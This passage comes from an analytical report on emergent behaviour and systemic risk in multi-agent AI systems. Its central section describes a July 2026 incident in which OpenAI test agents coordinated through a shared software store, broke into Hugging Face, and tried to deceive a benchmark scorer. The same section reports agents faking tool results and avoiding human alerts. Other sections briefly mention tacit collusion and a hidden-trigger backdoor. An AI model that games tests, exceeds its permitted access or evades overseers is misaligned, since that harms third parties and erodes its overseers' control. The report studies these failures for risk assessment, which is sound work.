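- The plain version explained the game and recommended halving the range.
- The persona version also gave each agent a character, with a name, an occupation and a personality.
- The third version kept the personas and told agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them.

The connections were the same throughout, so any difference between conditions came from inside the agents.

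Short games inflate estimates of information. Two agents, each recorded as high or low, have four joint states and therefore 16 possible transitions from one round to the next. Almost a quarter of the games ended before round ten, too soon to observe all 16. Riedl therefore shuffled the records of each game, typically 200 times, and recomputed the scores. The real records count as evidence only if they score higher than the shuffled ones. One kind of shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys lasting roles. Another reordered the rounds in short blocks, which destroys longer patterns of mutual adjustment.

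The typical group had a higher whole-minus-parts score than its shuffled records under all three instructions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so an assessor could not use this score to tell whether a particular group was coordinating.

The results for the other main measure, synergy between pairs of agents, depended heavily on the method of analysis. The *p*-values in the table give the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no synergy.

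| Analysis | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses recorded at two levels, time trends removed | synergy | synergy | borderline (*p* = 0.10) |
| Three levels, time trends removed | synergy | synergy | none found (*p* = 0.99) |
| Three levels, compared with simulated agents that only halve the range | none found (*p* = 0.999) | none found (*p* = 0.90) | synergy (*p* = 0.03) |

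Riedl considers the last comparison the strictest, because it removes whatever agents would produce by each following the feedback on their own, and attributes the 0.99 above it to sparse data. The choice of comparison is reasonable, but changing the baseline reversed the conclusion in all three columns, and a result of 0.03 from one of many analyses is modest support.

The effect on predictability was much clearer. When agents were told to think about others, the current guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error, but not under the other two instructions. But three agents' guesses were hardly better predictors than those of the best pair among them, so this was mostly alignment. Agents also took on more distinct roles, with some guessing consistently higher than others.

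None of this made GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. That fits the game, in which agents have to pursue the same target with different guesses. The choice of model made a larger difference. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60% to 75% of games, while groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B won 5.5% to 14%.

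| | Guessing game |
|---|---|
| Agents | ten language-model agents |
| Components | one shared model, instructions, personas, each agent's record of the game, the program that adds up the guesses |
| Interactions | indirect, through the shared feedback |
| Feedback | top-down and negative, with a tendency to overshoot |
| Type | IIa by its sign, though many groups oscillate |

A diagram would have shown that ten agents would correct the same error at the same moment, but not which groups would avoid the resulting swings, because it would be the same for all three sets of instructions and for every model.

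### Groups that answer differently from their members

A more direct test is to put the same questions to models alone and in groups. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) used 90 moral statements, such as that it is a duty to share food equally with a stranger in a survival situation. Six models rated their agreement from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of six that took turns in a shared chat for four rounds. The isolated models received the same instructions as the groups, which told them they belonged to a group.

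The first agent to speak in a group has not seen anyone else's answer, so it should respond like an isolated model. Erisken and colleagues confirmed this for every model they tested. Later differences therefore probably came from the conversation.

The paper reports that when all six agents ran on the same model, their final answers differed from those they gave alone in about two thirds of the comparisons. The results it lists are slightly weaker, with six of twelve clearly below the 5% level and one at the threshold. Most of the differences were small. They are also less certain than the *p*-values suggest, because the test counted each agent's final answer separately, and agents that have just agreed with one another are hardly independent. Some groups also gave more extreme answers than their members did alone.

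Groups with one agent from each of the six models allow an approximate test of emergence, which is to subtract the average of the models' isolated answers from the group's answers. For statements about causing harm for a greater good, the group was far from the average, with an effect size of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing both the statements and the rating scale removed the difference, even though the same number should still have expressed the same view.

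Erisken and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that agents gave for their answers. It attributed convergence to peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude and 0.2% of those from Gemini, although both models were in the same kind of chat. Adding a supervisor told to talk agents out of their first answers raised the share attributed to peer pressure from 28.5% to 43.9%. The agents' stated reasons may not be their real ones. The instructions also invited agents to adopt a stronger argument, and the researchers chose these instructions partly because they usually led to agreement. As with collective bias in the naming game, showing single agents a range of other answers might reveal much of the effect without running a group.

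### Every agent meets its specification, but the system does not

Safety engineers care most about differences that violate a requirement. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define emergent effects in those terms. A designer has a specification *F*\* for the whole system but usually has to give each agent a simpler one of its own, *F*₁ to *F*ₙ. An effect is emergent if

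*F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₙ all hold, but *F*\* does not.

The demonstration uses two agents on a grid. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. Some agents plan their routes and others learn by trial and error, but each works out its behaviour alone, as if the agents came from different suppliers.

In the first experiment, two agents had to collect five coins as quickly as possible. One agent was equally far from two coins and picked the one that the other agent would reach first. It then headed for the next coin, arrived late again, and kept following the other agent without collecting anything, so the task took 20 steps. The researchers tried two remedies. They gave planning agents a map on which the penalty for each step fell slightly in one direction, which broke the tie. They made learning agents count a coin as further away if the other agent stood in the path.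 In 20 further layouts, 15 of which had produced chasing, the remedies saved at least four steps on average.

In the second experiment, the agents start at equal distances from a doorway and need to swap rooms. Both take the shortest route, meet in the doorway and stay there until the program stops them after 30 steps. When one agent takes a detour, the learning agents finish in 13 steps and the planning agents in about 17. The detour is longer than the route that agent would choose alone, so the original version would have scored better in a test of single agents.

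This definition is useful because it identifies a fault and something a designer can change. But it makes emergence depend on what someone wanted, so a traffic jam would not be emergent if the road's owner did not object to it. In a market, the agents' owners do not share a specification. Pricing programs that keep prices high may satisfy every seller's goals and violate only the regulator's. Altmann and colleagues note that the global specification may not be known accurately in practice.

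### What the observer can see

Vega and Nowzari argue that every definition of emergence depends on the observer. They compare a flock of starlings with a light show in which 400 drones form the image of a bird. Engineers tend to call the drones a swarm because they judge the result, whereas biologists and psychologists disagree because they judge the process. A group pattern can be defined exactly. For instance, agents are circling if their average speed is above zero and they are all equally far from their common centre. Anyone can check this from the agents' positions, but the positions do not show how the agents produce the circle. On this view, an observer who learns more about a system may change their mind about whether its behaviour is emergent, even if the system stays the same.

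Riedl and Rosas accept part of this objection. They say that theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to measure redundancy. They recommend that researchers state these choices and the null model (the baseline without coordination), and try alternatives. The verdict depends on these choices, but others can check it because the same choices and data will give the same verdict. The reversals in the guessing game show how much the choices can matter, so it would be safer to fix them before seeing the results.

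No measure can make up for missing records. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is an example. In early 2026, posts there that seemed to show the agents becoming conscious made international headlines. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an access key could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. The paper also cites an analysis of Moltbook's first three days that described the attribution of posts to humans or AI as "fundamentally ambiguous".

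*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for interaction effects on the same network by measuring how far agents adapted to one another, how long any agent's influence lasted and whether a consensus formed. The agents' behaviour mostly stayed the same, whoever they interacted with. Influence faded quickly, and no stable structure developed, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a shared social memory. They conclude that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to produce a society. Agents in the naming game did converge, but they shared a task, and most earned points for agreeing.

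If Moltbook's agents barely responded to one another, much of what looked like collective behaviour may have been thousands of agents acting separately, each shaped by its model and its owner's instructions. One could test this by checking whether an agent's later posts resemble those of its conversation partners more than those of randomly chosen agents discussing the same subject. Ruling out human authors would also require the platform to record which posts people had written or requested.

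## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation found one another, divided up work and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. By design, the agents had no interaction structure, because each was meant to work alone.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave the first account of the attack, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the most detailed study of how the agents behaved, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They used about 1,300 transcripts of agents'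 actions and reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had sent.

### The task and the course of events

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to the instructions, any other route would count as a failure. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be beaten in the specified way, which the test's developers had not intended. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks (22%).

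On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets that let them run for days. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests so it could measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

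| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving notes for one another in a shared software store |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an improvised message board, and they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity brings the store down, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| 8 July | Agents start new boards in the rebuilt store, including the main one at about 23:00 |
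| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them |
| 11 July | Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's servers in the early morning, and by about 16:00 one is running its own code there |
| 12 July | At about 01:30 many of the agents stop running at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets.

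Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing where it came from. It described the attacker as a single "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI was investigating a separate alert about its own network when it found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. The companies then realised they might be investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

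### The intended structure and the real one

The agents ran in separate containers, but they all installed software from one store, an internal copy of a product called Artifactory. The store was not designed to hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could see traces of other agents' work and leave traces of its own.

| | Intended | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Links between agents | none | messages in the store, open to all or addressed to one agent |
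| Use of the store | supplies software | also holds messages, files and shared tools |
| Memory | an agent's own record, which ends with its run | messages that outlast the agents that wrote them |
| Work | one task per agent | shared projects, with parts assigned to different agents |
| Source of instructions | the test | the test and other agents |

A developer looking for connections between the agents would have found no messaging tool. The agents were linked through the store, which everyone thought of as infrastructure, just as the espresso programs were linked through a price. Because the store could carry any text rather than a single number, the agents turned an indirect interaction into something close to direct conversation. At least 39% of the roughly 63,000 text messages were replies that named a sender or recipient.

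The agents also built further connections themselves. They set up personal mailboxes, moved files through outside services and eventually extended the system to Hugging Face's servers. Their actions changed the system's structure from day to day, whereas the participants in the market crash and the laboratory games acted within a structure that somebody else had set up.

### Memory, division of labour and recruitment

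Sharing discoveries matters most when a project needs several of them in sequence. Suppose it needs three, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a 0.005³ chance, or one in 8 million, of making all three, and the chance that at least one of 700 agents working separately does so is less than one in 10,000. If the agents post what they find, only one of the 700 has to succeed at each step. The chance of that is 1 − 0.995^700, or 97%, and the chance of completing all three steps is about 91%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, which is doubtful when most of them run on the same model.

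The real attack advanced in this way. On 9 July, the agent that had founded the board asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Another agent took up the search, found some a day later, and found the first weakness in Hugging Face's systems the following morning. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and a different one got much further that afternoon.

The board also let work continue after an agent's run ended. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent this successor a file of notes, and the successor took over. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to the successor.

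Some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing. The experiments on scoring are the clearest example of something no agent could have done alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot observe the scoring that follows. Several agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. They gained nothing from this information, but later agents could use it.

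Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. They add that this is hard to establish without further experiments, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents instead of helping them. By 13 July, the agents had not found the general way of cheating that they were looking for.

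### Why they attacked

Most of the board's users had tasks that could not be solved. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They set out to deceive this scorer and hoped Hugging Face's servers would hold information about how it worked.

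Wijk and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 of them showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have shown both interests, the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

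As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never checked transcripts, so the scorer the agents feared did not exist and they could have passed by submitting their flags. Much of the activity on the board, including most of the reason for the attack, was therefore based on a mistaken belief that the agents shared. The founder passed this belief to its successor as an established fact, which resembles the error cascades in smaller teams. But many agents could have drawn the same conclusion from the paper, and the published evidence does not show how many learned it from the board.

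The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

These findings about motives are less certain than the dates and message counts. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and could not rule out deliberate deception. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had faked, although all the fakes they found were small tests.

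### Runaway growth or new roles

Agents on the board responded to a record that hundreds of others had written, and their responses changed it. This is top-down feedback, so the behaviour is at least Fromm's Type II. Individual agents also sent each other many messages, as in Type Ib.

Positive feedback, the distinguishing feature of Type IIb, is hard to demonstrate here. If each new message attracted more agents, who then wrote more messages, the board's growth should have accelerated. But 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours, while in the next three hours only 23 more agents joined and the number of new messages fell to 765. Many of the later users arrived because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so the number of users depended partly on OpenAI's schedule.

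The attack fits Type IIb better. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Imitation may not explain this rise. People in a street open their umbrellas at the same time when it starts to rain because they all see the rain, and hundreds of agents with the same interest may likewise have reacted in the same way to the same news. Only 21 of the 100 agents above mentioned helping the others as a reason, and 25 had received an assignment. But the news came from earlier work on the board, and each success drew in agents that went on to produce the next one. This is positive feedback, whether or not the agents imitated each other.

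There was also negative feedback. The agents developed the commands HOLD, STOP and VETO to keep one another from interfering with shared work. When one agent tried a risky experiment and never reported back, others warned everybody against repeating it. An agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked for permission, received a veto and gave up the idea. The system did not always work, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. This mixture of feedback suggests Type IIIa, but the negative feedback mostly regulated how the agents worked together and did little to oppose the attack itself. Activity dropped because of a lack of useful results and because many agents stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the main coordinators.

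For Type IIIb, Fromm requires new roles and a barrier that had kept them from appearing. Coordinators, recruiters, project owners and volunteers for risky experiments appeared among agents that had started with the same role. The separation between the agents could count as the barrier, and the discovery of the store as the event that broke it. However, these roles lasted only a few days, whereas Fromm's examples are new species and scientific revolutions. The roles were probably not new to the models either, because OpenAI had trained its models to delegate work to one another with an official collaboration tool, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people run projects. As in the naming game, this training does not make the result less emergent.

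The rush into the attack is therefore best described as Type IIb, and the organisation that preceded it as Type III with some features of IIIb. An assessor who used only the Type IIb label would miss the division of labour that made the attack possible.

### One model with one goal

The agents' similarity probably made cooperation easier. They often understood messages that seem far too short to make sense, which Wijk and colleagues attribute to a shared model and similar tasks. They also had the same ideas independently. Two boards started about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes separately. The first mailbox received no messages, but the second started a practice that other agents copied.

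Sharing a model was not enough to make agents join, though. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join if they had a harder task or more room to reason. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour was not unique to the research model. Their 5% share does not show that they were less inclined to join, because neither report states how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

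Training may have created a second, slower loop. OpenAI says the research model was being trained while the earlier, unintended board was available. In rare cases during training, agents improvised ways to communicate and training reinforced the behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply. If communication helped agents earn rewards, and those rewards made later versions of the model more likely to communicate, this was positive feedback through the model. It would also help explain why OpenAI's erasure of the messages on 6 July had so little effect, since the model may have kept its tendency to look for other agents.

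Nobody has published the experiments that would separate these causes. Researchers would have to run the same agents with a read-only store, then give them only solvable tasks, then mix in unrelated models. Outsiders cannot do this with the research model because OpenAI has shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI reported from preliminary tests that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's commercial products. This suggests that components inside the agents matter a great deal, but it does not show how a connected group would behave.

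The investigation by Wijk and colleagues also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or nearly anything outside 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents, including into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

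### What OpenAI could have known beforehand

| | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Agents | about 1,200 language-model agents on the main board, about 700 of them in the attack; staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Components | two language models, one of them dominant; the test and its instructions; the shared store; later, outside services |
| Interactions | through the store, first as traces and then as messages |
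| Feedback | positive through shared discoveries, and possibly through training; weaker negative feedback through holds, vetoes and warnings |
| Type | IIb for the rush into the attack; III for the organisation behind it |

A diagram drawn in June would have shown that the agents were not isolated, provided the analyst had included the store and asked who could write to it and who could read the result. It could not have shown that the agents would attack Hugging Face, which was not part of the system until they connected to it.

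An internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in May. The staff who answered the alert on 27 June also found one, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not recognise the significance of the communication between agents. In early July, the company treated the problem as a break-in to its software store. It closed the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests, but all the agents still shared one store, and they had a new message board running the next day.

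## From interaction structure to systemic-risk assessment

By late June 2026, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using a message board, but they let the tests continue. They had found an unplanned link without working out what harm it might cause. Risk managers treat finding such a link and assessing its potential harm as separate tasks. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, uses the term "failure mode" for a way in which a system can fail. A failure mode becomes a risk only when someone also considers how likely it is and how severe the consequences would be.

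A structure diagram helps identify failure modes. Darius and colleagues try to extend this analysis to systemic risk by imagining systems that could exist in the near future and tracing the effects of the agents' interactions step by step. They do this for electricity markets and welfare benefits, and draw both in Agentology, their diagram notation.

### Agents that trade electricity

The electricity scenario has four levels. The lowest is homes with solar panels, batteries and smart appliances, where agents decide when to use, store or sell power. The second is "virtual power plants", which pool many homes and sell their combined capacity. The third is national grid operators, where people make the decisions today but AI agents might one day forecast demand or allocate reserves. The fourth is the cross-border lines that connect the national grids. The parties can trade in many separate markets,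 but the power flows through one connected network.

The first pattern is herding. A weather forecast leads several trading programs to buy electricity contracts, and the price rises slightly. Trend-following agents then buy too, and reports in the trade press attract more buyers, until traders take their profits or a power station fails and the price collapses. In the study's example, the forecast is for plentiful renewable energy, which would normally suggest lower prices, but a forecast of scarcity could start the same loop. Darius and colleagues cite research by Chang and colleagues showing that participants in energy markets followed one another more during extreme oil price swings and crises such as COVID-19. This is good evidence for the loop, though not for AI agents in particular.

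The scenario is about blackouts as well as prices. For herding in a market to cause a blackout, equipment on the grid would also have to respond to the price. Suppose 500,000 home batteries, each charging at 5 kilowatts, all start when the price falls below the same threshold. Demand jumps by 2,500 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. If each agent instead waited a random time of up to an hour, demand would rise by about 42 megawatts a minute. The agents, the price feed and the connections are the same in both cases.

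The second pattern is tacit collusion between the programs that bid for large suppliers, which the OECD and the British energy regulator Ofgem have both warned about. In a simulation by Paudel and Das, learning programs set prices for charging electric cars, and their index of tacit collusion was between 0.14 and 0.45, which Darius and colleagues describe as moderate. Darius and colleagues add that herding and collusion could strengthen each other, but give no evidence for this. Herding could easily weaken collusion instead, because it makes a market more erratic, and random changes in demand reduced collusion in the experiments by Calvano and colleagues.

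In the third pattern, trend followers share the market with contrarians, who sell when prices look too high, and manipulators, who fake the start of a trend and profit from those who follow it. Darius and colleagues expect chaos, with bubbles forming and bursting continually. They infer this from the mixture of short-term positive and long-term negative feedback, which is Fromm's Type IIIa, and not from a simulation. But such a mixture can also be calm. Let *x* be the gap between the price and its normal level. Followers push the price by *m* times its last change, and contrarians pull it back by a fifth of the gap:

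*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *m* · (*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t*−1)) − 0.2 · *x*(*t*).

A disturbance soon fades if *m* is 0.5, but if *m* is 1.1, the price swings more and more widely around its normal level. Neither case is chaotic, since chaos would need responses that change with the size of the gap. Real traders may well respond that way, but someone would have to measure whether they do.

The fourth pattern is the longest chain of events. Agents that each see only part of the grid learn to send one another signals that people cannot read, so operators can no longer tell normal communication from an attack. An attacker learns the signals and sends false ones. The agents stop cooperating successfully, and local failures spread into a blackout.

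There is some evidence for most of these steps, but it comes from different systems. Learning agents develop their own signals in laboratory tasks. In another experiment, a hidden trigger made cooperating agents choose their worst action instead of their best. A cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 households in Ukraine in 2015, and during Italy's 2003 blackout, failures in the power grid and the communication network made each other worse. Neither blackout involved agents with a private language. Even if each of five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole chain would occur only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Darius and colleagues do not estimate any of these probabilities.

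The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the second step may not be necessary. The agents in that attack communicated in messages that investigators could read, so a company that watched only for unreadable signals would have missed them.

### Risk labels that become a social score

In the welfare scenario, public authorities use agents to check claims, make payments and look for fraud, and citizens use agents to apply on their behalf. Darius and colleagues know of no multi-agent systems in this field yet. They base the scenario on simpler automated systems, mainly SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which the Dutch authorities used to detect benefit fraud, tax evasion and breaches of labour law.

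The scenario describes how one agent's label for an applicant could become a general score of that person's worth, even though nobody designed such a score.

| Step | What the study reports about SyRI | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| An agent labels an applicant "high risk" | SyRI did not officially use ethnicity or gender, but data such as place of residence and household size stood in for them | Agents also pick up subtler signs, such as the tone or timing of an application |
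| The label spreads | Authorities could pass it to other agencies, and did not tell the people concerned | Other agents treat it as a fact about the person |
| The agents agree | Authorities often relied on similar data and scoring methods | Agents take one another's labels as confirmation, and a shared norm forms |
| Checks and money follow the label | Authorities used SyRI only in poor districts | Agents learn to concentrate checks there by themselves |
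| People withdraw | Nothing directly comparable | People stop applying, agents take this as a fall in need, and budgets shrink |
| Trust breaks down | People reported feeling powerless and like second-class citizens | Citizens' agents leave the system on their behalf |

SyRI best supports the early steps of the scenario. It shows that a system can disadvantage a group without using the characteristic that defines it, and that a label can be passed on without the evidence behind it. But SyRI was a single system operated by people, so it cannot show how agents would interact. The fourth row is particularly weak evidence of emergence, because officials chose the districts before SyRI produced any labels there.

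The third step is the most plausible of the conjectures, because it requires only that people make a common mistake about evidence. Suppose 2% of applicants are committing fraud, and an agency's agent flags 90% of them along with 10% of honest applicants. Because most applicants are honest, a flagged person has only about a 16% chance of being guilty. If three agencies made independent checks with the same accuracy and all flagged the same person, the probability would rise to 94%. If all three ran the same model on the same data, it would stay at 16%. An official who sees three flags and does not know that they came from the same model could greatly overestimate the chance that the person is guilty.

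Darius and colleagues also describe a loop in which extra checks in a district uncover more offences, which then justify further checks. The loop's strength matters as much as it did in the espresso market. Suppose two districts each have fraud in 2% of cases, and inspectors make 800 checks in the first and 200 in the second. They find 16 cases in the first and 4 in the second. If the authority divides next year's checks in proportion to these finds, the first district again gets 800. The unfair division then lasts indefinitely, but it gets worse only if the authority reacts more than proportionally. If it used the squares of the finds, for example, the first district would get 94% of the checks. Under either rule, the records would seem to show that the first district has more fraud.

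The last step may work against the cascade. According to the study, the Dutch protests against SyRI led to widespread demands for its abolition, and opponents took the system to court. Darius and colleagues regard public protest as a correction that could not have come from inside the system. Distrust provides negative feedback if it leads people to organise, but the feedback may be positive if they withdraw quietly, because the agents then lose the information that would show they were wrong.

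### Seventeen risks in seven categories

The study identifies 17 risks. Three come from its examples of Fromm's types, six from a literature review, and four from each scenario.

| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Communication | inadequate communication, where agents exchange too little to do their job; observation sensitivity, where they overreact to changes in one another's behaviour; uncontrollable communication |
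| Start-up | initial signal propagation, where an early mistake spreads and persists |
| Limit | collective quality deterioration, as when models learn from one another's output; strong coupling; herding behaviour; strategic misalignment, where agents adapt sensibly to a harmful pattern and so reinforce it |
| Exit | emergent distrust, where some agents leave and the system fails or loses its legitimacy |
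| Coalition-building | echo chambers; power imbalance, where a few agents steer the rest; tacit collusion |
| Resource management | mismanagement of shared resources; discriminatory resource allocation |
| Complexification | unpredictable evolution; lack of system-level safety; chaotic negative behaviour |

The evidence for these risks varies widely. The evidence for mismanagement of shared resources comes from an experiment by Piatti and colleagues, in which groups of language-model agents drew on a common resource that would collapse if they took too much. Only the most advanced of the 15 models tested ever sustained the resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54% of cases. The evidence for emergent distrust comes from how people reacted to systems like SyRI, and no AI agent has yet withdrawn from a welfare system.

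The list is a useful prompt, particularly for risks that are easy to forget, such as what happens if many agents leave. It is much less useful for getting from a diagram to a risk. The categories follow different principles, with some based on when a problem appears and others on what the agents are doing or what they share. For example, Darius and colleagues class herding as unstable Type IIb emergence in the electricity scenario, but then list it among the limit risks, which they describe as stable patterns that a system settles into. They acknowledge that patterns common to their scenarios are still hard to find. Their study did not cover how to prevent the risks.

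### Sorting by what the agents want

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, start from the agents' goals instead. This report for the Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together.
- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others.
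- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although they were supposed to compete.

A simulated driving test shows how miscoordination can arise between competent agents. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. Another model described the road scene to both. The pair trained on different rules failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each driver would have coordinated well with drivers trained on the same rules. A diagram of who can see whom would be identical for both pairs, so an assessor would have to compare the agents' rules to find the problem.

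Knowing agents' goals also helps assessors judge whether better models would help, which they can't tell from the interaction structure. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and understanding one another. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents pursue their own interests more effectively.

The report adds seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of the three failures.

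| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | agents know different things and may mislead one another |
| Network effects | a small change in agents or connections changes the whole group's behaviour |
| Selection pressures | training or competition favours agents with harmful habits |
| Destabilising dynamics | agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops |
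| Commitment and trust | agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they should not |
| Emergent agency | a group acquires abilities or goals that its members lack |
| Multi-agent security | attackers exploit the links between agents, or use many agents at once |

Both studies mention the 2010 stock market crash. Hammond and colleagues assign it two factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but none of their three failures. That seems right, since the traders were neither failing at a shared task nor secretly cooperating, but it means that the main part of the scheme does not cover the best-documented case of agents' interactions causing a crash. Darius and colleagues mention the crash as an example of how herding ends. Herding is at least a mechanism, but it means that agents imitate one another, and the programs in this crash followed quite different rules. An assessor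 who relied on the herding label might recommend more varied trading programs, which the market already had. Neither scheme has an entry for the shortage of buy orders that made that afternoon dangerous.

### When more links help

Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can bring down others. More lending links can make this better or worse, depending on the size of the first loss.

Suppose ten banks each have enough capital to absorb a loss of 10. One fails and cannot repay part of what it owes the others. Any bank that loses more than 10 also fails, and passes the rest of its loss on to the banks that lent to it. Depositors bear any loss that the banks cannot absorb.

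| Who lends to whom | Further failures if the first bank cannot repay 45 | If it cannot repay 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends equally to every other | 0 | 9 |
| Each bank lends to one neighbour, in a circle | 4 | 9 |
| Five separate pairs lend only to each other | 1 | 1 |

With full connections, the loss of 45 splits into nine losses of 5, which every bank survives, but the loss of 180 splits into nine losses of 20, and all the banks fail. The other nine banks can absorb at most 90, their combined capital. In the circle, the first lender absorbs 10 of the 45, fails and passes on 35. Three more banks fail before the remaining 5 reaches a bank that can absorb it. In the pairs, neither loss spreads beyond the pair, but depositors bear more of the smaller loss than in the other two networks.

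The fully connected network is therefore the safest of the three against the smaller loss but one of the two worst against the larger, so an assessor could not tell from the diagram alone whether to add or cut links.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, make a related claim about language models that exchange messages. They expect dense connections to speed up both coordination and contagion, and sparse connections to limit the spread of errors but make them harder for the group to correct. They propose measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents. They argue that three things matter: the structure of the connections, how much of the agents' reasoning people can follow, and how far the agents' goals drift apart. The framework is conceptual, and the paper leaves experiments for later.

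Dense connections help banks because each lender bears a smaller part of a shared loss, but a false statement does not weaken when nine agents read it. To benefit from dense connections, agents have to compare what they receive from different sources and give little weight to a single message that disagrees with the rest. This works only if the sources are independent, and agents in a debate may all be repeating the same mistake.

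### Guidance from Australia

Reid and colleagues wrote their guide for an organisation that controls all its agents. They describe four typical arrangements and mark how exposed each is to six failure modes.

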